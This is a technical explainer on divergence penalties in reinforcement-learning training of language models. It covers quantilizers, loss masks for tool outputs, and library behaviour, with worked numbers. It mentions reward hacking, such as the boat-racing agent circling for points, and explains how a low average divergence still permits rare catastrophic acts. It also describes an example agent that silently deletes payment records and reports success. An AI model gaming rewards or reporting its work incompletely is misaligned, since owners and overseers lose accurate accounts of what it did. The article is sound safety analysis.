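# Where divergence penalties apply in tool-using and multi-agent language-model systems

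## What is a divergence penalty, and why is it seen as a safety measure?

A divergence penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that lowers the model's score as its behaviour moves away from that of an earlier model, which stays fixed. Developers use it mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes text, receives a score for it, and changes so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. The penalty helps prevent unstable training. Many researchers also treat it as a safety measure, reasoning that a model that stays close to a reasonably well-behaved predecessor should behave reasonably well too.

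People developed that argument for models that answered a prompt with one piece of text. The same kind of model now searches the web, runs programs and hands work to other models, which makes it much less obvious what "staying close" means. The penalty itself is still simple enough to work out by hand.

### The objective

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software uses those probabilities to draw the next token. A model viewed this way is called a *policy*. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

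Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, the reward. It may come from a reward model (a second network that has learned to predict human judgments) or from a verifier, a program that checks whether the answer is right. The training software samples many answers and adjusts the policy's weights so that the tokens of well-scoring answers gain probability. With a divergence penalty, the quantity to maximise is

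J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, y is an answer it generates, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and E is the average over the policy's answers. The *reference policy* π_ref is the fixed earlier model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference policy's probability of the same answer, averaged over the policy's answers. The number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

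If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.1, the ratio is 5. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, so the token contributes 1.61 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With β = 0.1, this lowers the reward by 0.16. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the contributions of successive tokens add up. *Lecture 10* of Nathan Lambert's course on training language models shows the procedure in a few lines of code. The policy writes an answer, the code looks up each token's log-probability under both models, and the differences are summed.

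A single token's contribution to the divergence can be negative, although the divergence itself never is. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5 where the reference gave 0.1 and 0.9. The second token contributes −0.59 nats, but the divergence is the average of the two contributions, 0.51 nats.

Because the average runs over the policy's own text, the penalty is larger for adopting a token the reference rarely used than for dropping one it used often. If the policy stops using a token that the reference used a tenth of the time, the divergence is only 0.11 nats. If the policy starts using, a tenth of the time, a token that the reference used once in a million, the divergence is 1.06 nats. Most of the penalty's appeal as a safety measure comes from this asymmetry.

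According to Lambert, the developers who first trained language models on human feedback chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β, by at most 2% per step, to keep the policy near that target. Developers have since switched to a small constant β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, to no penalty.

A penalty for diverging from a fixed reference is called an *anchor*. It is easy to confuse with a *trust region*, which limits how far the policy may move from the recent version that produced the current training samples. The safety argument needs an anchor because a trust region moves with the policy, so a long training run can end arbitrarily far from its starting point through small steps alone.

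### The best policy under a penalty

For any β above zero, exactly one distribution over answers maximises the objective. It comes from the reference by multiplying each answer's probability by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaling, so that the probabilities again sum to one:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the rescaling constant. The proof takes two lines. Substituting the formula for π\* into the definition of divergence gives KL(π ‖ π\*) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z, and rearranging turns the objective into

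J(π) = β · [log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*)]

Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*. Training with the penalty therefore pulls the policy towards π\*, a tilted copy of the reference.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses a toy case that shows what β does. There are five possible answers, to which the reference gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn nothing, so the reference is right half the time. Working out the optimum for several values of β gives:

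| β | Factor on each right answer, before rescaling | Chance of a right answer | Divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 52% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 0.69 |

A large β leaves the policy almost unchanged, while a small one moves nearly all the probability onto the answers that earn the most reward. The three right answers keep the same relative proportions at every β. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the distribution 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0, which is the reference with its wrong answers filtered out. Dymetman proves that this distribution is the closest to the reference among all policies that are always right.

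When β is exactly 0, the preference disappears because the score depends only on reward. A policy that always gives the first answer then scores the same as the filtered reference, although it is 2.30 nats from the starting point and the filtered reference is 0.69 nats away.

The penalty discourages departures from the reference model but doesn't rule out any answer, whatever the value of β. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so the reference never gives an answer zero probability. An answer that starts at one in a billion can become more likely if its reward is high enough.

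### Why staying close looks safe

Developers can rarely write a reward that captures everything they want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It circled a small area, hitting the same boost repeatedly, and never finished the race. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the training measure without doing what the developers intended. A large language model can find such shortcuts quickly. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), a paper on training models for lower-resource languages, describes a divergence term as the most common remedy.

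One argument for the penalty is that it limits the consequences of errors in the reward model, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives as the penalty's main purpose. A reward model learns from a certain range of text. Inside that range, its errors should be small enough for training to push the policy in a useful direction, but outside it a high score may mean very little. Holding the policy near its starting point may keep it where the scores are informative.

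The other version is about conduct. If a trusted model would almost never do some terrible thing, then a policy close to that model should almost never do it either, whatever the reward favours. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from this principle. "Trusted" here means only that the model reliably avoids the particular outcomes the developers fear; it need not be wise or kind in general.

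KL divergence suits this purpose better than more obvious measures of distance. Suppose a policy raises the frequency of one act from once in a billion times under the reference to once in a hundred, and raises the frequency of a harmless phrase from 49% to 50%. Both probabilities rise by about 0.01, so a measure that adds up differences in probability would treat the two changes alike. The KL divergence is about 0.15 nats for the first change and about 0.0002 for the second, which is more than 700 times smaller.

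A good deal rests on the reference. If it would readily do harm in some situation, an anchor preserves that readiness. And as Cohen and colleagues point out, the reference is usually a model that predicts what people would write, so closeness to it is not the same as closeness to any person whom the developers trust. (How well the penalty restrains models in practice is a further matter, and an empirical one.)

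### A stronger limit: the quantilizer

The argument so far is intuitive, but Jessica Taylor worked out a version with a guarantee while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her 2016 paper, explains the idea. The agent starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as one that weights actions by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility. Then, instead of taking the best one, it draws at random from the top fraction q, keeping the trusted distribution's proportions. Taylor named such an agent a *quantilizer*.

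Suppose there are 1,000 plans, all equally likely under the trusted distribution, and one of them is a disaster that the utility function mistakenly ranks first. An agent that maximises utility picks the disaster every time. Sampling from the trusted distribution picks it once in 1,000 draws. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 samples from the 100 highest-ranked plans, so it picks the disaster once in 100 draws.

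Sampling only from the top fraction q of the trusted distribution multiplies the probability of each surviving action by 1/q and sets the others to zero. An action at the cut-off may keep only part of its original probability before this scaling, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times the harm it does, so it is at most 1/q times what the trusted distribution would have caused, or ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. At q = 1 the agent imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions that distribution allows.

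The bound is attractive because the designer doesn't need to know in advance which actions are dangerous. It holds for every way of assigning harm to actions, as long as harm is never negative. For a given cap of 1/q, no other strategy obtains more utility than quantilization. According to Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019), quantilization requires that the designer be able to put everything important into either the utility function or the demonstrations, and that the hidden part of the outcome be mostly a matter of harm. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, the guarantee fails, and only plain imitation still provides one.

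Carey also built small quantilizers for three simulated games with misleading rewards. In all three, the ordinary reinforcement learner gamed the reward, and the quantilizers did better on the true measure. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizers did clearly better in one game and somewhat worse in the other two. *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, which seems fair.

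A limit on average divergence is weaker than a quantilizer's cap. In the earlier example, an act's probability rose from one in a billion to one in a hundred. That made it ten million times as likely, but the divergence was only about 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a divergence of 2.30 nats from its trusted distribution, about fifteen times as much, yet it makes no act more than ten times as likely. An approximation from Kwa and colleagues shows why. If a policy copies the reference except that it commits some very rare act with a small probability α, and the reference's probability for that act is p, the divergence is roughly α · log(α/p). The ratio α/p is enormous, but the formula uses only its logarithm and multiplies that by the small α. So a low average divergence rules out frequent strange behaviour but allows occasional strange behaviour, which is a problem if a single occurrence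 would be a catastrophe.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tilted optimum π\* also has a cap, since it makes no answer more than exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference model does. At β = 0.05, the value Lambert gives for one current training library, this cap is about 485 million, and a quantilizer with the same cap would have a q of roughly two in a billion. The cap holds only for a policy that reaches the optimum exactly. Dymetman argues that when a network cannot represent the optimum, lowering β tends to drive it towards a handful of high-scoring answers.

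MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason may be that small changes in likelihood compound. An agent that quantilizes each of twenty decisions separately with q = 0.5 at most doubles the likelihood of each choice, but a particular sequence of twenty choices can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. A mild limit on each step therefore gives little protection if the harm comes from the whole sequence. Systems built on language models now routinely make twenty decisions in a row.

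### The parts of an agent

An *agent* here is a language model that works on a task over many steps and acts through software. The model only writes text, including *tool calls*, which are short structured passages that name a tool and give its input. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines the *harness* as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails that make a working agent out of a model. The harness carries out each tool call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Anthropic describes this exchange in its own systems as a function that takes a name and an input and returns a string.

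Some agents also start other agents. In the usual arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, an *orchestrator* splits up the task and hands the parts to *subagents*. Each subagent works in a separate context, reading and writing its own text, and returns a summary. In one of the company's examples, a subagent goes through more than 2,000 tokens of a customer's order history and passes on the 50 to 100 that matter.

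Suppose the owner of an online shop asks such a system to work out why last month's sales total is wrong and fix it. The orchestrator writes a few lines of reasoning and then a tool call that lists the files in the accounts folder. The harness runs the command and returns sixty lines of file names. The orchestrator then starts a subagent and tells it to find out how the shop's payment provider records refunds. The subagent runs several searches, reads a dozen web pages, and reports back in three sentences, the only part of its work that the orchestrator reads.

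The orchestrator now writes a thirty-line program, which the harness executes. The program goes through 200,000 payment records, deletes those that look like duplicates, recalculates the total and prints one line, "412 records removed." Anthropic explains that when a model works this way, only the output of the executed code reaches its context. The orchestrator therefore reads only that line and reports to the owner that the total is now correct.

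A *rollout* is the full record of such a run, including the model's own text and everything returned to it. The file names, the three-sentence report and the printed line are *environment tokens*, which are in the orchestrator's context but were not written by it. The web pages and the 412 deleted records never entered that context, though the deletion is the only step that could do the owner serious harm. The penalty is a sum of log ratios over tokens, and in training a *loss mask*, a list of ones and zeros, determines which tokens count.

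## Which tokens of a tool-using run carry the penalty?

In most current training code, the divergence penalty covers only the tokens that the policy wrote. The rollout also includes search results, program output and messages from other agents, but the loss mask is zero at those tokens, so they add nothing to the penalty. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave an early and clear statement of this rule in *Search-R1*, for which they trained small open models to answer questions using a search engine.

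One example question asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume named Curious. The trained model writes a sentence of reasoning, then a query between two search tags. When the closing tag appears, the harness pauses the model, sends the query to a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and pastes the results into the text between two information tags. The results identify the singer as Britney Spears. The model then searches for her birthplace, runs one more search on the town, and answers "McComb, Mississippi". A model the same team trained without search named Beyoncé as the singer and answered "Houston".

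### Building the mask

The simplest way to build the mask is to let it grow with the rollout. Each time the policy finishes a stretch of text, the training software adds a one for every token in it. Each time the harness pastes something in, the software adds a zero for every pasted token. Suppose a run with a single search comes to 1,000 tokens:

| Segment | Written by | Tokens | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
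| Reasoning | Policy | 150 | 1 |
| Search query | Policy | 30 | 1 |
| Retrieved passages | Search engine | 700 | 0 |
| Answer | Policy | 120 | 1 |

Only 300 of the 1,000 tokens carry the penalty. The instructions and the question come before the rollout and don't count either.

After the run, the software computes every token's probability under both models, so the retrieved Wikipedia text has log ratios just as the policy's own tokens do. Multiplying by the mask removes the ratios for the retrieved text. If the policy's own tokens average 0.05 nats each, the divergence for the run is 15 nats. At β = 0.001, the value Jin and colleagues used, the penalty would lower the run's reward by 0.015, where a right answer earns 1. The query, the only text in the run that had any effect outside the model, accounts for 1.5 of the 15 nats.

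The retrieved passages still affect the penalty, because both models have them in context when they assign probabilities to the 120 tokens of the answer. The answer's penalty therefore depends on how much more likely the policy is than the reference to produce it given these search results.

### The objective with a mask in it

Jin and colleagues write the mask as an indicator, I(y_t), which is 1 if the model generated token y_t and 0 if the token came from the search engine. They trained models with two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a second network to estimate how well a run is likely to go. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead compares each run's reward with the average for several runs on the same question. Both algorithms give each token an *advantage* A_t, a number that is positive if the run went better than expected and negative if it went worse.

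For one rollout under GRPO, the quantity to maximise is

J = (1/N) · Σ I(y_t) · [ min(ρ_t·A_t, clip(ρ_t, 0.8, 1.2)·A_t) − β·k_t ]

where N is the number of tokens with I(y_t) = 1, or 300 in the example. The ratio ρ_t compares the token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the version that produced the rollout. Clipping that ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 removes the incentive to move further in one update, which makes this part a trust region. The anchor is the last term, in which k_t is the token's estimated contribution to the divergence from the reference policy.

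The published equation shows the divergence as a single symbol outside the sum over tokens, which leaves open whether it includes retrieved text. Jin and colleagues say after the equation that the masking also applies to the KL term, so the formula above puts k_t inside the masked sum.

### Why leave the retrieved text out?

The usual reason for excluding retrieved tokens from the penalty is that the model didn't choose them. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that these tokens don't reflect the model's reasoning, so learning should concentrate on what the model controls, such as when to use a tool and what to answer.

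Without the mask, the policy loss would raise the probability of every token in a rollout that goes well and lower the probability of every token in one that goes badly. In the example, 700 of those 1,000 tokens would be Wikipedia text. A right answer would make the model better at reciting the passages that the search engine happened to return, while a wrong answer would make it less likely to produce those same accurate passages. Neither change has much to do with searching or answering well. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based on the author's own training runs, warns that an unmasked model learns to predict the search engine's output as though that output were its own choice. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Search*, describe the result as noise in the gradient, the signal used to update the model's weights.

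All of this concerns the policy loss. The case for leaving retrieved text out of the KL term rests on the definition of the divergence, which is an average over what the policy writes. A log ratio on a Wikipedia sentence records only how the two models differ in predicting Wikipedia. (Whether the safety guarantee loses anything by the omission is a separate question.)

Jin and colleagues tested masking by training the same models with and without it, using PPO, and then scoring them on seven sets of questions. The score is the share of answers that match the expected answer exactly:

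| Test | 7B model, masked | 7B model, unmasked | 3B model, masked | 3B model, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.480 | 0.388 | 0.406 | 0.346 |
| TriviaQA | 0.638 | 0.567 | 0.587 | 0.484 |
| PopQA | 0.457 | 0.391 | 0.435 | 0.365 |
| HotpotQA | 0.433 | 0.325 | 0.284 | 0.241 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.382 | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.244 |
| Musique | 0.196 | 0.108 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| Bamboogle | 0.432 | 0.304 | 0.088 | 0.104 |
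| Average | 0.431 | 0.343 | 0.303 | 0.262 |

Masking raised the average score by about a quarter for the 7B model (seven billion parameters) and by about a sixth for the 3B model (three billion). The paper's claim of a consistent improvement is true of the 7B model, but the 3B model did slightly better without masking on Musique and Bamboogle. It did badly on both either way, and the gap on Bamboogle was two questions out of 125.

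This is decent evidence that masking makes a search agent better at its task, but we can't learn much from it about the penalty. The experiment compares masking with no masking and doesn't treat the policy loss and the KL term separately. With β at 0.001, most of the gain probably comes from the policy loss.

### What training libraries do

Few teams write this machinery from scratch, so the defaults of a handful of open-source libraries decide how most published agents get their masks.

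verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support*, a documentation page last updated in May 2026, describes a mask that grows message by message. Each time the model produces a message, the software formats the conversation once without the new message and once with it, converts the difference into tokens, and adds a one for each. The marker that opens the model's turn stays out, since the harness supplies it.

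Building the mask during the run records which tokens came from the model and which from a tool. According to *Agentic RL*, a 2026 post on handling tokens in agent training, software that converts the whole conversation to tokens at the end has lost this information and must search the text for role markers, which differ between model families. Errors in that search can go unnoticed. verl warns that a mismatch with a model's chat format can train the model on turn boundaries that never occur in practice while "nothing fails at runtime", so the library now checks a few fixed conversations before the first rollout.

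Other libraries use different notation for much the same rule. Twinkle's *Multi-Turn Rollout* labels every token of a tool's reply −100, which conventionally means that the loss skips that position. Swift's *Multi-turn Training* lets whoever writes the agent's loop choose which tokens count toward the loss by attaching a separate loss mask to each response.

In TRL, a popular library from Hugging Face, *grpo_trainer.py* computes the policy loss at every position, adds β times the KL estimate and, for most loss types, multiplies the total by a single mask that removes tool output. The divergence reported to developers during training is averaged over the same unmasked tokens. TRL's documentation, *GRPO Trainer*, notes that β is 0 by default, so the trainer neither applies the penalty nor reports the divergence unless the user sets a nonzero β.

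In the same file, the policy loss and the KL term sometimes cover different tokens. One option keeps the policy loss only on the tokens where the model was most uncertain about what came next. The code applies this filter before it adds the KL term, so if a developer keeps the most uncertain fifth of the tokens, 60 tokens in the example would carry the policy loss and all 300 would still carry the penalty. Another option discards poorly rewarded rollouts from an outdated version of the policy. This filter is also applied before the KL term is added, so a discarded rollout no longer contributes to the policy loss but still pulls the model towards the reference.

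In its recommended setting, the "luspo" loss type computes one policy-loss value for the whole rollout and scales it by the number of unmasked tokens. The KL estimate still has a value at each position, but the code in this version of the file never multiplies those values by the mask. With this loss type and a β above zero, the penalty would therefore include the 700 retrieved tokens and any padding at the end. This looks like an oversight, and it may affect few people because both settings are non-default.

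PyTorch, the software framework under most of these libraries, has an option in its own reinforcement learning package that drops a token from the loss if half the squared log ratio between the policy and the reference exceeds a threshold. For a token with a probability of 0.5 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference, this value is 1.3. The option is meant to keep updates stable, but if a developer applied the same filter to the KL term, the tokens that had drifted furthest from the reference would receive no penalty.

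Recent papers mostly follow the common rule. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) trains an agent that composes images over several rounds, with one model proposing edits and a verifier commenting on the results. The loss and the KL estimate use the same mask, which includes every token of the agent's structured commands, including punctuation. Tool results and the verifier's comments serve only as context.

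Some masks also exclude text that the policy wrote. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026) describes a system in which a solver proposes an answer and an inspector checks it. One variant trains only the role that made the mistake. If the inspector rejects a correct answer, the mask keeps the inspector's tokens and drops the solver's. Because the mask multiplies both the policy loss and the KL term, the solver's tokens lose their penalty as well. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a paper on training without answer labels, removes the final answer from both terms and keeps only the reasoning. In the 1,000-token example, that would leave 180 tokens with a penalty.

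The penalty usually applies to the tokens selected by the mask, which developers design to assign credit and blame to the right text. These are roughly, but not exactly, the policy's own tokens.

### In the reward or in the loss

verl gives developers two places to put the KL term: the reward and the loss. nano-verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, the manual of a related library, specifies that turning on the loss version means leaving the penalty out of the reward. The choice sounds like a detail of implementation, but it changes which decisions the penalty discourages.

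When the penalty is part of the reward, the software subtracts β times the log ratio at each token before computing the advantages. A token's advantage depends on everything that follows it, so later divergence also lowers the advantage of earlier tokens. Suppose an unusual query returns pages that lead the policy to write an answer that is very unlikely under the reference model. The penalty on the answer then lowers the advantage of the query's tokens too.

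When the penalty is in the loss, as in GRPO, training adjusts each token's probability according to the divergence at that token alone. If a search query retrieves pages that lead the model to an answer the reference model finds unlikely, the penalty makes that answer less likely given those pages, but it doesn't discourage the query. This may not matter much for a model that writes one short answer, but it matters more for an agent, because its early choices determine most of what it reads later.

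Penalties in the loss also tend to use a different formula for the divergence. The log ratio of a single token can be negative and varies a great deal, so Hugging Face and *Don't Peek at the Answer* both use

k = r − log r − 1, with r = π_ref/π

which is never negative. In the earlier two-token example, where the log ratios were 1.61 and −0.59, the values of k are 0.81 and 0.21. Both pairs average 0.51 nats, so k is a sound way to *measure* the divergence.

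Training, however, depends on the formula's slope, not its value. The slope of k with respect to the token's log-probability is 1 − r. When the penalty is part of the reward, the corresponding factor for the token's own divergence is the log ratio. The table compares the two factors, leaving out β and any later rescaling. Training lowers the token's probability when the factor is positive and raises it when the factor is negative.

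| Policy's probability | Reference's probability | Factor with the penalty in the reward | Factor with k in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 11.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −9.00 |

When k is in the loss, the force against a token the policy has just started producing never exceeds 1, however rare the token was under the reference, but the force in favour of a token the policy has nearly stopped producing can be very large. This reverses the usual asymmetry, in which adopting a rare token is penalized more than dropping a common one.

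Averaged over the policy's choices, the update is the sum of π · (1 − π_ref/π) · ∇log π over all possible tokens, where ∇ is the slope with respect to the model's weights. This splits into the sum of π · ∇log π, which is zero because probabilities always add up to one, minus the sum of π_ref · ∇log π. The remaining term, −∑ π_ref · ∇log π, equals the slope of KL(π_ref ‖ π). This is the divergence with its two models swapped, so it averages over what the *reference* would write. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million token, swapping the models reduces the divergence from 1.06 nats to about 0.11.

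The result holds when the rollouts come from the current version of the policy, and approximately when they come from a slightly older one. Both library families offer a remedy. nano-verl has variants of its estimators, marked with a plus sign, that report the value of one formula but use the gradient of half the squared log ratio, which makes the log ratio the factor. Hugging Face has an option that multiplies k by ρ_t, and for a fresh rollout the gradient of this product also has the log ratio as its factor. Without further detail, "uses a KL penalty" in a paper may therefore refer to either of two penalties with rather different gradients.

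The position of the penalty also affects the mask. A token's advantage depends on later rewards, so a penalty left on a retrieved token could change the advantage of the query before it. verl's PPO code avoids this by skipping tool output when it computes advantages. It passes credit for a right answer from the start of the answer directly to the end of the query, ignoring any penalty on the 700 tokens between them. verl's GRPO code adds up the rewards at every position without applying the mask, so an earlier step has to set the penalty on retrieved tokens to zero.

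### Text with an uncertain author

The masking rule depends on knowing who wrote each token, which is sometimes unclear. When the perfume-question model produces neither a query nor an answer, Jin and colleagues' harness inserts the line "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." into the rollout. The line reads like the model's own reasoning, but the harness wrote it, and the definition of I(y_t) covers only generated and retrieved tokens. By the logic of masking, it should get a zero, since rewarding it would teach the model to repeat the harness's words.

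When a model copies text from its search results, the same sentence can appear twice in a rollout, masked in one place and unmasked in the other. In the system of Zhao and colleagues, the policy finishes its searches and then writes out the evidence it needs, under instructions to keep the original wording. A frozen model from another family tries to answer the question from that evidence, and its success forms part of the policy's reward. Zhao and colleagues mask the search results but not the copied evidence, because the policy generated it and they want the policy to learn which facts to pick out.

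This follows the rule correctly, but a penalty on copied text probably has very little effect. The reference is conditioned on the same page and instruction, so it also assigns a high probability to each next word of the sentence. If the policy gives each copied token a probability of 0.99 and the reference gives it 0.98, a fifty-token sentence adds only about 0.5 nats, regardless of its content. The choice of which sentence to copy may add more, but the first few words largely settle that choice.

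Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, remove the search engine from training. Their model writes a query and then generates the search results itself, from memory, between the same information tags. This avoids paying for thousands of real searches, and they found that the trained models could use a real search engine afterwards. Fan and colleagues mask the generated results during training and report that doing so helps.

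In self-search, the policy writes the search results itself, but the mask still excludes them. With a real search engine, it hardly matters if training changes how the policy would predict a results page, because the policy never has to write one. In self-search, the same weights produce the reasoning, the answer and the invented results, so training on the reasoning and the answer can also change the results. If the KL term uses the same mask, the objective doesn't measure that change. In that case, a self-search run with the same proportions as the earlier example would contain 1,000 tokens written by the policy, 700 of them without a penalty.

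Developers who train a customer-service agent often have another language model play the customer. verl adds the customer's turns to the rollout in the same way as tool results. Its mask is one only on the assistant's messages, so the penalty skips the customer's words. Even if the policy persuaded the customer to give a particular reply, the penalty applies only to the messages that did the persuading. Reports from a separate, frozen subagent also get zeros in the orchestrator's rollout.

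Whether a summary's tokens carry the penalty depends on how the developer has set up the run. A long task can fill the model's context, and many harnesses then replace the older part of the conversation with a summary. If the policy writes the summary, those tokens are ordinary samples and should get ones. When the run continues from the shortened context, the same words are input and should get zeros. If a different model writes the summary, it gets zeros throughout. A developer could also keep only the part of the run after the summary for training. The penalty would then not apply to the summary, even though the policy wrote it and all its later decisions depend on it.

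Shortening the context also changes the comparison on the tokens that do carry the penalty, since both models' probabilities depend on the preceding tokens. verl's developers describe a version of this problem with some of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose standard chat format deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns. By default, the library keeps that reasoning during training, but an agent that uses the standard format in production will not see it. The penalty may therefore have compared the policy and the reference in contexts the deployed agent never encounters. The library has a setting that trains with the production format instead, and its developers say they are still working out how much the mismatch matters.

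## Does leaving out tool outputs weaken the guarantee?

In theory, leaving tool outputs out of the penalty does not weaken the guarantee. If the tools respond by the same rule whichever model calls them, the divergence over the policy's own tokens equals the divergence over whole rollouts, including tool outputs. This divergence also limits how much more likely any consequence of the rollout can become, even one inside a program whose workings the model never sees. But over a long run, the divergence can grow to so many nats that the limit no longer excludes anything.

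### Why the environment's terms cancel

Suppose an agent gets a task x, writes some text a₁, reads a tool's response o₁, writes a₂, reads o₂, and continues until it finishes. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the probability of such a sequence as a product in which the agent and the environment take turns:

P_π(τ) = π(a₁ | x) · P_env(o₁ | x, a₁) · π(a₂ | x, a₁, o₁) · P_env(o₂ | x, a₁, o₁, a₂) · …

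Here τ is the rollout, P_π(τ) is its probability when the policy acts, and P_env is the probability that the tools give a particular response after everything that has happened so far. If the reference policy did the same task with the same tools, the product would have π_ref in place of π, but the P_env terms would be identical. Dividing one product by the other removes them:

log [P_π(τ) / P_ref(τ)] = Σ log [π(a_t | h_t) / π_ref(a_t | h_t)]

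where h_t is everything that came before a_t. Averaged over the policy's rollouts, the left side is the divergence between whole rollouts, and the right side is the divergence over the tokens whose mask is one.

In the search for the singer's birthplace, suppose the policy writes a certain query with probability 0.3 and the reference with probability 0.1. The search engine then returns a certain page with probability 0.2, and the policy writes its answer with probability 0.5, where the reference gives it 0.25. The rollout has a probability of 0.03 under the policy and 0.005 under the reference. The ratio is 6, and its logarithm is 1.79 nats, of which the query contributes 1.10 and the answer 0.69. The search engine's 0.2 is a factor in both probabilities, so it cancels and the ratio can be computed without knowing it.

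*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows this cancellation explicitly for agents that solve math problems with a code interpreter. Some later papers skip the step. For example, *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines a rollout's probability as the product of the probabilities of only the agent's own tokens. That product is only part of the rollout's probability, but it gives the same ratio between two models.

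Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the total divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, in the contexts that the policy reaches. So a developer can find the divergence between whole rollouts by adding up the log ratios of the tokens that the mask keeps.

### What a penalty on tool outputs would measure

The software could still compute a log ratio for each tool token. It would compare π(o | h) with π_ref(o | h), which are the two models' *predictions* of what the tool will return. Neither is P_env, the probability with which the tool really returns it. Averaged over real outputs, the log ratio comes to

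KL(P_env ‖ π_ref) − KL(P_env ‖ π)

which is positive if the policy predicts the tool better than the reference does.

Suppose a test program prints "passed" nine times out of ten and "failed" otherwise. The reference expects each result half the time, while the policy has learned the true frequencies. Scoring the output would add 0.37 nats to the penalty, even if both models run the program equally often and react to its results in the same way. If the policy were the worse predictor, with the two sets of expectations swapped, the contribution would be −0.37 nats, and this could offset a real change in what the agent does. (With the estimate k in the loss, there would be a penalty in both cases, since k is never negative.)

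Some developers want training to change the model's predictions of tool outputs. *ECHO* (2026) trains terminal agents with the usual GRPO loss on the agent's own tokens plus a loss for predicting the terminal's output. This needs no extra rollouts, and the model learns something about how the terminal responds even from a failed run. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) adds a similar objective for predicting the next observation. A divergence penalty on tool outputs would work against this training.

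Verma's handbook warns that a model trained to imitate tool output may invent a confirmation screen instead of calling the tool and reading the real one. The masked penalty covers this behaviour, because tokens the policy writes in its own turn have a mask of one. If the reference would have called the tool at that point, the divergence will be large. A change in how the model predicts tool output affects the outside world only if it changes what the model writes, and the penalty applies to that text.

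*Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model* (2025), which trains a small agent to match a larger one, also leaves observations out of the KL term by default. A developer who wants the model to learn observations can add a separate term for them.

### From the rollout to its consequences

What matters to the owner of the online shop is whether the agent's program deletes valid payments, which happens outside the orchestrator's context.

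The cancellation extends to such hidden events. We can enlarge τ to include the 200,000 payment records, each step of the program's execution, and the web pages that the subagent read. Each added event multiplies the probability of τ by the probability of that event given everything before it. This factor cancels as long as it is the same under both models, so the enlarged rollout has the same divergence as the policy's tokens alone.

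The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that passing two distributions through the same process cannot increase the divergence between them. Sorting outcomes into groups is one such process. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, study an agent that picks the next safety test to run. A parser assigns each of the agent's responses, however worded, to one of eight tests. The divergence between two models over the eight choices is therefore at most their divergence over full responses, and it can be much smaller if the models differ mainly in wording.

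For a single event, there are only two groups: the rollouts in which it happens and the rest. Let a be the event's probability under the policy, b its probability under the reference, and D the total divergence. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, includes a short proof that

D ≥ a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The proof splits D into three parts. The first comes from the difference in how often the event happens, and it equals the right side of the inequality. The other two come from differences among the outcomes where the event happens and among those where it doesn't. These two parts are never negative, so D is at least as large as the right side.

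Given b and D, this inequality sets a ceiling on a. For an event that happens once in a million runs under the reference, it works out as follows:

| Total divergence (nats) | Highest possible probability under the policy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41% |
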